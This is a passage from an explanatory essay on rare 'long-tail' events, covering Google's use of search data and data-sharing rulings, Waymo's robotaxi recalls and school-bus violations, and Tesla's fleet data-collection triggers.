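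There is good evidence that search changes quickly. Google's Instant Glue system uses only the last 24 hours of user behaviour, with a delay of about ten minutes. Oard gave the example of the query "nice pictures". On most days, people who type it want attractive images for a slideshow, but after a terrorist attack in Nice, France, most of them wanted news photographs. Users rephrased their queries and spent longer on the news photographs, which gave the search engine evidence of what they meant.

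"Nice pictures" was an old query with a new meaning, so it would not have counted among the 15%. Many of the queries in that 15% are only new wordings of familiar questions. The share of new phrases can therefore overstate or understate how often a search engine gets a query it can't handle.

### Language models and unseen wording

Language models have helped most with new wordings. Google's engineers call Navboost a memorization system, and in that respect it resembles the learner in Hutter's model, which fails on anything it has not seen. Google's newer ranking systems, such as RankBrain and RankEmbed, generalize from queries with data to queries without any. RankEmbed converts queries and web pages into points in a mathematical space where similar meanings lie close together. A query that nobody has typed before then lands near familiar ones, and the engine can pick the pages nearest to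 it.

These systems also need much less user data. The District Court found that the older signals used up to a trillion examples and the newer ones about a billion. Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from one month of searches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice notes. But RankEmbed can do poorly on tail queries, according to the same notes, so generalization had not solved the problem of rare cases.

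In 2024, Mehta concluded that language models had reduced the need for user data without replacing it. Google still used Navboost, which did better than language models on some tasks, such as keeping results fresh. No witness, including Google's, had testified that the models could replace user data. That testimony dates from 2023, and the models have improved a lot since. By January 2025, Google was rethinking its whole search system to give language models a larger role, and was training its machine-learning models on less and less data, in some cases 60 or 90 days' worth.

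A chatbot may understand a question about a small town's new parking rules perfectly, but it still needs a search engine that has found the right page. Nick Turley, who runs the ChatGPT product at OpenAI, testified that a bit more than half of what its users want depends on long-tail queries, according to an excerpt published by the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Sharing the rare queries

In September 2025, Mehta decided that Google must share some of its data with competitors. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, he saw Google's scale as partly a result of its illegal conduct, and data sharing as a way to offset it. The data include the records behind Glue, a system related to Navboost that tracks clicks, hovers and other behaviour. He called these records the "bread and butter of Google's scale advantage", quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's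 *New Court Docs*. He settled the final terms in December 2025, largely rejecting Google's proposals, according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge largely sides with DOJ in finalizing remedy* (2025).

Both sides appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the ruling and objects to disclosing the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, so as of early December the appeal had not settled whether the sharing order will stand.

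In Europe, the dispute has been about data on rare queries. Google had offered rivals a dataset since March 2024, but to protect privacy it left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed in the previous 13 months. That rule removed more than 90% of distinct queries, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). Rare queries are a real privacy problem, since people sometimes search for their own names, but they are also the queries on which a smaller search engine has the least data of its own. In July 2026, the European Commission rejected Google's method and ordered it to share much more detailed data. Google asked an EU court in September to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

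If either order takes effect, it will test the value of scale by giving a smaller engine more data, whereas Fox's experiment took data away from a larger one.

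## Waymo's fleet: new kinds of failure after 270 million miles

Philip Koopman (2018) warned about such situations, which a fleet has not yet met, using two imaginary fleets as an illustration. Both begin with an unsafe surprise about once in every million miles, and both drive a billion test miles. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring about once in 100 million miles. Testing turns up every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second fleet faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring about once in 100 billion miles. Testing turns up only about 1% of them, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

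The second fleet's engineers would have about 1,000 surprises to deal with, nearly all different, and the cars would end up almost as dangerous as before. Making surprises ten times rarer would take about 230 billion miles, or about 1,100 years at Waymo's 4 million miles a week. Engineers couldn't tell the two fleets apart by their failure rates at the start, but they soon could from the logs. About 99% of the surprises in the second fleet's log would be of kinds that appear only once, so the Good-Turing estimate would show that nearly all future surprises would be of kinds not yet seen.

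Koopman gave every kind of failure in each fleet the same rate. If the rates instead follow a power law, some kinds are frequent enough to find early, and progress never quite stops. Even with β = 1.25, each doubling of experience removes about 13% of the missing mass. The "ceiling" is then continued improvement that is too slow for any affordable amount of driving to make much difference.

The argument also assumes that fixing one surprise does nothing for the others, that engineers learn of surprises only when cars encounter them on the road, and that a car fails when it encounters one. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* suggested ways around these assumptions. Engineers could use road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, and cars could detect that something is unfamiliar and stay safe. So Koopman was predicting the failure of a method, not of self-driving cars.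 *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes the stronger claim that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement".

Waymo's cars do well on ordinary roads. The company reports that they have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which limits how much harm surprises can have done so far. For every 100 injury crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo's cars had about 18, so surprises of every kind can have caused no more than 18.

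### Power cuts and floods

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and stayed there, and the company had to take its cars off the streets. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the problem to the cars' inability to drive without working signals. Waymo, however, said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars made the congestion worse.

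By that account, a single dark signal was familiar, and the trouble came from having so many at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars normally asks for help once in ten hours, and each request takes a worker two minutes. On average, three or four workers are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask once in ten minutes, the same service needs 200 workers. Years of experience with isolated dark signals would not have exposed this weakness, because it appears only when many cars need the same support staff at once.

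In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman called remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of robotaxi safety, but said that companies need to get serious about how well it works. The power cut supports both points. Human help can cover situations that the software has never learned, unless too many arise at once.

Floods can also affect many cars at once, although the flood that led to a recall involved only one. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported the event to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads a car might slow for such water but not stop.

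The car had detected the danger but responded wrongly. This suggests that detecting a surprise isn't enough to keep a car safe, since it must also respond in a way that suits the situation. Stopping is usually right in front of deep water, but it can be dangerous in fast traffic, and during the power cut stopped cars helped to block the streets.

Waymo recalled all 3,791 of the vehicles it could run without a driver. In a software recall, the cars generally stay in service while the company changes their software or the conditions in which they drive. On the day of the event, Waymo applied an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. When it filed the report in May, it was still working on a final remedy.

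In the discovery model, this lowers pᵢ, the rate at which the fleet meets one kind of trouble. The failure rate falls at once, even though the software is no better at handling floods. A taxi company can do this easily because it can refuse trips. But the cars then collect hardly any further experience of flooded roads.

### Closed freeway lanes

A freeway commuter may pass a lane closure every week. Waymo had tested on California freeways for years but began offering public freeway rides only in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

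Within half a year, Waymo's cars began driving onto closed ramps and lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The software had failed to recognize the construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo took its cars off freeways, and in June it recalled 3,871 of them.

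The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the update on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25.

In the autumn, cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, based on the recall documents.

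| Dates in 2026 | Reported entries into closed freeway lanes | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Limited freeway driving until it had better handling of closures |
| May 18 | 7, in the Bay Area | Stopped freeway driving, updated the software, and resumed on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3 | Stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a recall |

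The November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to a filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). That wording suggests that Waymo was trying to keep cars away from closures as well as, or instead of, teaching them to recognize closures. A few days later, three cars drove past cones into closed lanes.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles says three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame on November 5, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Those cars may have been involved in some of the eight earlier incidents, or they may be the three that the filing places on November 9. If they entered on November 5, they are not evidence against the update made on November 6. Either way, the autumn incidents as a whole are evidence against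 the June update.

Starting November 11, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the state noted Waymo had already made corrections after the incidents of May 18. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. On November 19 it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and at the end of the month it still had no final fix. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents and no car hit anything.

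Waymo's vehicles reportedly entered closed lanes 24 times in seven months, with a major update partway through. This seems to contradict the discovery model's rule that fixes are permanent, but "closed lane" may be too broad to count as one kind of failure. Recognizing a sign at the top of a ramp is different from recognizing a row of cones beside a moving lane, and the closures in the autumn may have differed again. The published descriptions are too brief to show whether the June update failed on cases it was meant to cover, or worked on those and missed others.

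The 13 entries in spring also happened on only three dates, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. The cars run the same software, so they share mistakes as well as improvements, and a layout of cones that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. Human drivers vary more, so if one drives into a closed lane, most of those behind will probably not follow. Engineers learn much less from seven cars making the same mistake on one day than they would from seven unrelated mistakes.

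### Police in the road

On November 6, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that workers can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting a traffic break soon after moving to California. Hogan had never heard of the practice and was confused to see a police officer swerving with lights on, but worked out what the officer probably wanted, slowed down and stayed behind. This suggests that people can handle an unfamiliar situation correctly the first time, although Hogan concludes that robotaxis will have to meet such situations and solve them one at a time, as people do.

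Waymo's second recall of November 19 also covered the whole fleet, and concerned driving where police officers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6.

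Officers direct traffic fairly often, and things block a car's view all the time, but the combination is unusual. This may be one reason driving has such a long tail of rare events. With 100 ordinary elements, such as a cyclist, heavy rain or a parked van, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Most are harmless, but a fleet that had to learn each dangerous combination separately would be in much the same position as Koopman's second fleet. A system that had learned the individual elements well enough could handle most combinations without having encountered them.

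### Why expansion restarts the discovery curve

Of these failures, the case of the officer who disappeared from view is closest to the truly rare events Koopman described. Power cuts and floods are rare in any one place, and they are especially difficult because they can affect many cars at once. Closed lanes are common on roads where the fleet had carried passengers for only a few months when the failures began.

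Driving on city streets provides little evidence about freeway closures, so a single mileage total can mislead. Eight incidents occurred in the 37 days from October 1 to November 6. At 4 million miles a week, that is about one per 2.6 million miles of all driving. If a tenth of those miles were on freeways, the rate would be about one per 260,000 freeway miles.

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has driven 250 million miles on city streets and 10 million on freeways. Each type of road has its own new kinds of trouble, with equally long tails and β = 2, so the missing mass for each type falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the miles driven on it. The fleet has driven 25 times as many miles on streets as on freeways, so it meets new kinds of trouble five times as often per mile on freeways. If it used to drive only on streets and now does a tenth of its driving on freeways, its overall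 rate of new trouble per mile rises by 40%, even though the cars are as good on city streets as before.

Another 30 million freeway miles would halve the rate of surprises on freeways, whereas halving the rate on streets would take another 750 million street miles. A company that keeps adding cities and types of road can therefore keep learning quickly per mile for years. In one sense this avoids diminishing returns, because the cars become able to do more. But many of the new discoveries are problems the company took on by expanding, and they don't show that the old roads are getting safer any faster.

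Waymo's actual learning curve doesn't restart from zero in each new city, because skills such as staying in lane and watching for pedestrians carry over, and Waymo tests in stages before it opens a new service. But most of its 271 million miles come from three metropolitan areas, and by November 2026 it was operating in 15 cities, so its experience in most of them is only a small part of the total.

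### What recall counts leave out

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counted the June recall as number six, so the two in November bring the total to at least eight. Earlier recalls involved telephone poles, gates and chains, and school buses, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). The recall count may not track how often new kinds of failure appear, so the many recalls in 2026 don't necessarily mean that surprises are becoming more frequent.

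That would ignore the fleet's rapid growth. Waymo drove about 144 million miles in the nine months to the end of June 2026, more than in all the years before. Even if its cars had learned nothing, we would expect more than half of their surprises to fall in those nine months. With β = 2, the fleet would have found nearly half as many new kinds of failure in that time as in all the years before, while the missing mass per mile fell by almost a third. Engineers had foreseen this effect. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, took Koopman's argument to mean that very rare events would become visible once companies put many more vehicles on the road.

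Recalls are also an odd way to count kinds of failure. Closed freeway lanes led to two recalls, while the San Francisco power cut, which affected many more people, led to none. A recall can be based on a single event, as the flood recall was, or on 13. The number of vehicles recalled mostly reflects the size of the fleet, because a software defect is usually present in every car that runs the software. The rise from 3,791 vehicles in the flood recall to 4,488 in November does not mean that the later defects were worse.

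Recall dates can also be misleading. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over software that it had replaced the previous November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). A chart of recalls by filing date would show that problem six months after Waymo fixed it.

To estimate the missing mass, an outsider would need to know how many times each kind of failure occurred, including the minor ones, and how many miles the cars drove on each type of road. Waymo can probably compile these figures, but the public record contains mainly the failures that led to a recall, a crash report or a popular video.

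### How well the prediction has held up

Surprises have kept coming, as Koopman expected. Whether they have kept the fleet from being acceptably safe depends on the standard. If the cars must injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, then by Waymo's own figures they met that standard while surprises were still coming. California applied a stricter standard to freeways. It banned the cars from them after the recent construction-zone incidents because workers were standing in some of the places the cars had entered, even though nobody was injured.

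A low injury rate can hide that sort of danger. Most crashes have familiar causes such as drunkenness and distraction, and a machine that avoids those will have a very low average injury rate even if it handles unusual situations worse than people do. Mileage can rule out a rare disaster only down to a certain frequency. If some type of disaster happened once in 90 million miles, a fleet would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 271 million. Seeing none would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower than that, but it could not exclude a rate of one in 500 million.

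Even this figure counts miles driven with older software, although every update can invalidate earlier experience, as Koopman noted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). If weekly updates made all earlier experience irrelevant, only the latest 4 million miles or so would count, and they could hardly rule out failures rarer than once in 1.3 million miles. Most updates leave most of the driving behaviour unchanged, so that is much too pessimistic. The right figure lies between the two, but it can't be determined from the mileage alone.

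Waymo's record is also not a clean test of the simple cycle of driving and fixing that Koopman criticized, because the company relies on a simulator, remote staff, weather restrictions and maps of planned closures as well. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* mentions that a fire insurer may be able to leave the most extreme losses to the government. Waymo does something similar when it hands a confusing intersection to a remote worker or keeps its cars off a road that might flood. It can run a useful taxi service this way without having learned the whole tail, a possibility that the claim about iterative improvement seems to leave out.

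These measures cost more as the fleet grows, though. If cars keep requesting help at the same rate per mile, twice as many cars need about twice as many remote workers, and each restriction removes trips that the company could have sold. The freeway restriction now covers the whole service. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in each car who can step in when the software next fails to recognize a closure.

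## Waymo and school buses: learning one known rare situation

The discovery model assumes that a kind of situation is dealt with once a fleet has encountered it. School buses are a good test of this assumption because the situation was already known. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a bus that is loading or unloading children on an ordinary two-lane road. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement from Waymo's chief safety officer that the company's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. Yet the cars kept passing stopped buses for months after Waymo had found a cause and corrected its software.

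### From one video to 19 violations

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side. A phone video of this spread online. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

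The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, according to the document that opened the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses that record passing vehicles, and a contractor sends likely violations to the district's police. Bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, but the Atlanta video led the district to review its footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late October it had found 12 Waymo violations. By November 20 there were 19, or about 1.5 per week of the school year, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code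 § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo.

Five of the 19 violations happened after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets for about four hours each morning and afternoon. Waymo declined, although this would have cut the violations immediately. It later restricted driving on flood-prone roads to get the same immediate effect on flood incidents.

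Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August, so Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of the total. Waymo's cars did worse than the average driver if they made up less than 0.3% of the traffic that met the buses. Waymo says its cars do better than people, but Koopman roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they did perhaps ten times worse.

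### A fault that came with an update

Waymo gave its explanation in December, when it recalled 3,067 vehicles. The software already had features to keep a car from delaying buses and other priority vehicles. A release that most of the fleet received in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

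If that is right, a change in one part of the software had made the cars behave worse in a familiar situation. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, but with earlier versions of the software that didn't show this fault. Koopman saw a problem for Waymo whether the failures were new or old, because either its past mileage had not predicted them, or the company had missed them or failed to act.

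Both may be true. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 violations unexplained. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, and any that happened before the new release must have had another cause.

| Step | Date | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| A car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on before the stop arm folds back | September 22, 2025 | 0 |
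| Waymo decides to send out a correction early | October 30, 2025 | 38 |
| Every affected car has the correction | November 17, 2025 | 56 |
| NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction was adequate | November 6, 2026 | 410 |

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first of these events, so the problem could be noticed without outside cameras. Engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents. It is unclear how much of that rise they saw in their own data and how much in tickets from Austin. Waymo paid each ticket on time, a district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026), so someone at the company knew about them. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how it had first learned of each incident.

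Outside cameras supplied the public count. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses had cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on somebody catching a violation. The Los Angeles school district had no documented violations, according to Blad, but that is weak evidence that none occurred unless something was recording.

At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 16 million miles in the 56 days between the first known event and the last installation. A fleet twice the size would probably encounter a new fault in half the time, but its engineers would not diagnose and correct it twice as fast. If the repair still took eight weeks, about twice as many failures would occur in the meantime.

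### Seven buses in a car park

Waymo collected targeted data on school buses in Austin, on a very small scale. In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin school district's transport, offered the company a car park and some buses. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses of different makes, and they tested for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo later said the tests were meant to improve its understanding of the lighting patterns on stop arms, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

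"The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. The district had counted 20 violations by early December and 24 by mid-January. On December 19, for example, a car moved through an opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross the street to a waiting bus.

I don't think these violations show that the session was useless. Waymo had needed several weeks to go from diagnosing a problem to correcting it in every car, so anything it learned in December may not have reached the fleet until January or later. But four hours in a car park could cover only a small share of the situations a car might meet. Suppose the relevant factors are the make of bus (seven), the direction from which the car approaches (eight), the light and weather (five), and whether the stop arm is about to open, opening, fully out or folding back (four). That makes 1,120 combinations,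 without counting hills, parked trucks, children or other traffic. A system that generalizes well doesn't need to see them all, but one that has learned only what a few buses look like at midday might need to see a great many.

The district's videos show some of this variety. Some cars did not stop before reaching the bus. Others drove past the first of its two stop arms, halted abruptly beside the bus, and then passed the second. Others stopped properly but pulled out around the bus a few seconds later. The first group may have recognized the bus too late, while the last looks more like the fault that Waymo described. Training on more pictures of buses might help with late recognition but not with that fault.

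A short session is also a poor way to check a correction. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, a test with 200 encounters has an 82% chance of showing no failure. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require about 3,000 encounters. Waymo's fleet may well meet that many stopped buses in a week of ordinary driving, so driving on public roads is a much more powerful test, but it exposes children to any failures.

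Koopman's essay on edge cases gives another reason to doubt that more data will always fix a known case. He speculates that the trouble lies in end-to-end learning, in which one large network learns to turn sensor data into driving. When such a network learns a bad behavior, engineers may struggle to work out which training examples would change it. Waymo's explanation for the autumn violations is more specific and does not obviously support him, but his suggestion could still apply to the incidents that Waymo has not explained.

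### The wrong answer on January 12

When its software can't interpret a scene with confidence, a Waymo car can use remote assistance. A person elsewhere gives it information or advice, but the car still drives itself.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of a wide street. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan. A fourth car passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents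 and makes safety recommendations.

The remote agent's error released the car. The software had correctly stopped it, and staying there would have done no harm. But School Bus Fleet's headline goes too far, because the NTSB's report is preliminary and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. The NTSB may look into why the car needed to send the agent a question. Shepardson, in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

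Koopman's case for remote assistance is that there are too many edge cases to train for, but people usually have the common sense to notice that something is wrong, slow down and muddle through. So a computer can do most of the driving and call on a person for the rest.

He argues that this is safe only if four conditions are met. The car must detect when it needs help, which is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The person must understand the scene, sometimes including what happened before the call. There must be enough time and some way to act on the answer. Finally, because people will sometimes make mistakes that the car can't detect, companies need training and monitoring to keep those mistakes rare. In January the car requested help and stayed safely stopped while it waited, but the agent's answer was wrong. The NTSB has not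 reported what the agent could see.

Even a small error rate among remote agents can cause regular mistakes in a large fleet. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 school buses a week, its cars request help with about 100 of them, and agents get 1% of the answers wrong. About one car a week will be told that it can pass a bus when it can't. Better driving software would reduce these errors only if it made the cars request help less often. Requiring two agents to approve each pass would cut the errors to about one every two years if the agents' mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake.

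### What the federal query has yet to decide

Violations became less frequent in the new year. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January and had issued 25 tickets by early March. Another car passed a bus on March 25, and the NTSB added that incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

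If so, the improvement in Austin is probably real. There were roughly 20 weeks of classes between the end of March and early November, so at the previous autumn's rate the district would have issued about 30 tickets. But a lack of tickets is less informative where buses have no cameras.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 17, 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the correction. The query will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

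NHTSA's statement is hard to reconcile with Austin's figures, since 19 of the first 25 or so violations there came before that date. Either NHTSA knows of many incidents outside the district's totals, or it left out many of the district's early ones. NHTSA lists only eight citations from Austin in its summary and keeps the overall count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

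The correction may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it, because the later period was longer and the fleet was growing. If the cars met five times as many stopped buses after the correction as before it, most incidents would still fall in the later period unless the correction reduced the rate of incidents per stopped bus by at least 80%.

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after every affected car had the new software. It is not yet known whether the original fault survived or other faults caused the later incidents. Waymo misjudged its repair if the original fault survived, but if the causes were different, the repair may have worked, and "passing a stopped school bus" covers several problems, each with its own rate. The January 12 incident seems to have had a different cause, because a person's answer allowed the car to proceed. NHTSA can press for a new or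 wider recall if it finds the repair inadequate. The NTSB's final report may not come until 2027 or early 2028, if Koopman is right that such investigations take 12 to 24 months.

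## Tesla and Mobileye: searching fleet data for failures

Waymo staged its school-bus scenes with seven buses in a car park. A carmaker with a million customers' cars on the road can instead collect rare scenes by programming the cars to detect a chosen situation and send back only matching footage, as Tesla has described doing. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, searches recordings it already holds. Two of its leaders argue that without such a search, learning from driving data is much slower than even the discovery model predicts.

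### Sending a trigger to the fleet

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent that dates back to 2018, explains the method using the example of a tire lying in the road. Engineers notice that the cars' network often fails to recognize such tires. They collect between 100 and 1,000 pictures of them and train a small program, called a trigger, to find more.

The trigger uses the output of a middle layer of the large network the car already runs. That layer's output represents the picture as features such as edges and shapes, so a few hundred examples can be enough to train the trigger, and it needs little computing power. Tesla can send it to the cars wirelessly without changing the software that drives them.

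Each car then scores its camera images and uploads any that pass a threshold. Engineers can add conditions, such as no more than one upload every 30 minutes, or pictures of tunnels only at dawn and dusk. People discard the false matches and label the rest, and engineers retrain the large network with the new pictures. Karpathy writes that a trigger for cobblestone roads could start returning pictures within minutes. The method works whether the software or a person is driving.

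False matches are likely to outnumber real ones. If one image in a million shows a tire in the road, and the trigger wrongly flags one in 10,000, people will have to look through about 100,000 images to find 1,000 tires. A stricter threshold would reduce this work, but it would also miss the odd-looking tires, half covered in snow or seen from a bad angle, that are most useful for training the network. To recover some of these, Karpathy suggests that when several cars report a tire in the same place, Tesla can have every passing car send pictures, whatever its trigger's score.

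Before a retrained version controls the car, Tesla can run it silently while something else, usually a person, drives. Tesla calls this shadow mode. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) gives the example of a network that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla first ran it in shadow mode, then turned it on once engineers were confident in it. These predictions are easy to check, because a few seconds later the other car either has moved over or hasn't. The wrong ones can become training examples without anyone labeling them.

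Silent runs are less informative about decisions. If the new version would have braked and the driver didn't, either may have been right, and the run doesn't show what would have happened if the car had braked. This may matter a good deal, because Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that performance followed a power law in the amount of data when they compared a model's choices with recorded driving, but not when the model's choices affected what happened next.

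By 2021, Tesla had 221 triggers running on about a million cars, according to *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, Dynamically Typed's summary of a talk by Karpathy, who then led Tesla's work on AI. After seven rounds of silent running, collecting and retraining, the company had a million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours of video. If each car drove for an hour a day, the fleet would drive a total of 2,800 hours in about four minutes, so Tesla kept a very small fraction of the video its cars' cameras captured.

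Engineers also turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions. These tests can catch a relapse like the one Waymo's cars had with school buses in September 2025, but only in situations that someone has saved.

A trigger makes a large fleet's experience usable, but it can't collect rare situations faster than the fleet meets them. A million cars that each drive 30 miles a day would meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation 30 times a day, so a perfect trigger would collect 1,000 examples in about five weeks. For a once-in-a-billion-miles situation, 1,000 examples would take about 90 years.

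### Ten billion miles with a driver watching

Tesla sells driving software called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires the customer to watch the road at all times. Customers had driven more than 10 billion miles with it by early May 2026, according to Carscoops. Sina Auto (2026) reported a later figure from Tesla in a one-line Chinese post: over 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17 billion miles, by November. That figure is for "assisted driving" and may include simpler features.

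Tesla's driverless service is much smaller. It began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a human supervisor. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) dates the first unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston to April 2026. Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026) reports that the cars had reached a million unsupervised miles by September 3. Su Yang (2026), in a Chinese report for Tencent on Tesla's third-quarter results, puts the total at nearly two million by the end of that month.

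On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include supervised driving. It could also be entirely driverless, because the driverless total doubled during September, growing about 20% a week, and would reach about 10 million after nine more weeks at that pace. A tracker that relies partly on reports from the public counts about 1,300 vehicles in the service, the vast majority of them in Texas and Florida.

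Customer-owned Teslas cannot yet drive unsupervised. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company promised in October to make this possible the following year.

By spring, Tesla's customers had driven at least 37 times as far with FSD as Waymo's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel, yet Waymo had a far larger driverless service. Miles driven therefore don't determine which company reaches driverless service first. The comparison is weaker evidence about triggers, because Waymo's cars carry detailed maps and more kinds of sensors, and nobody knows how FSD would perform if Tesla had trained it on randomly chosen footage.

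### Why common scenes drown out rare ones

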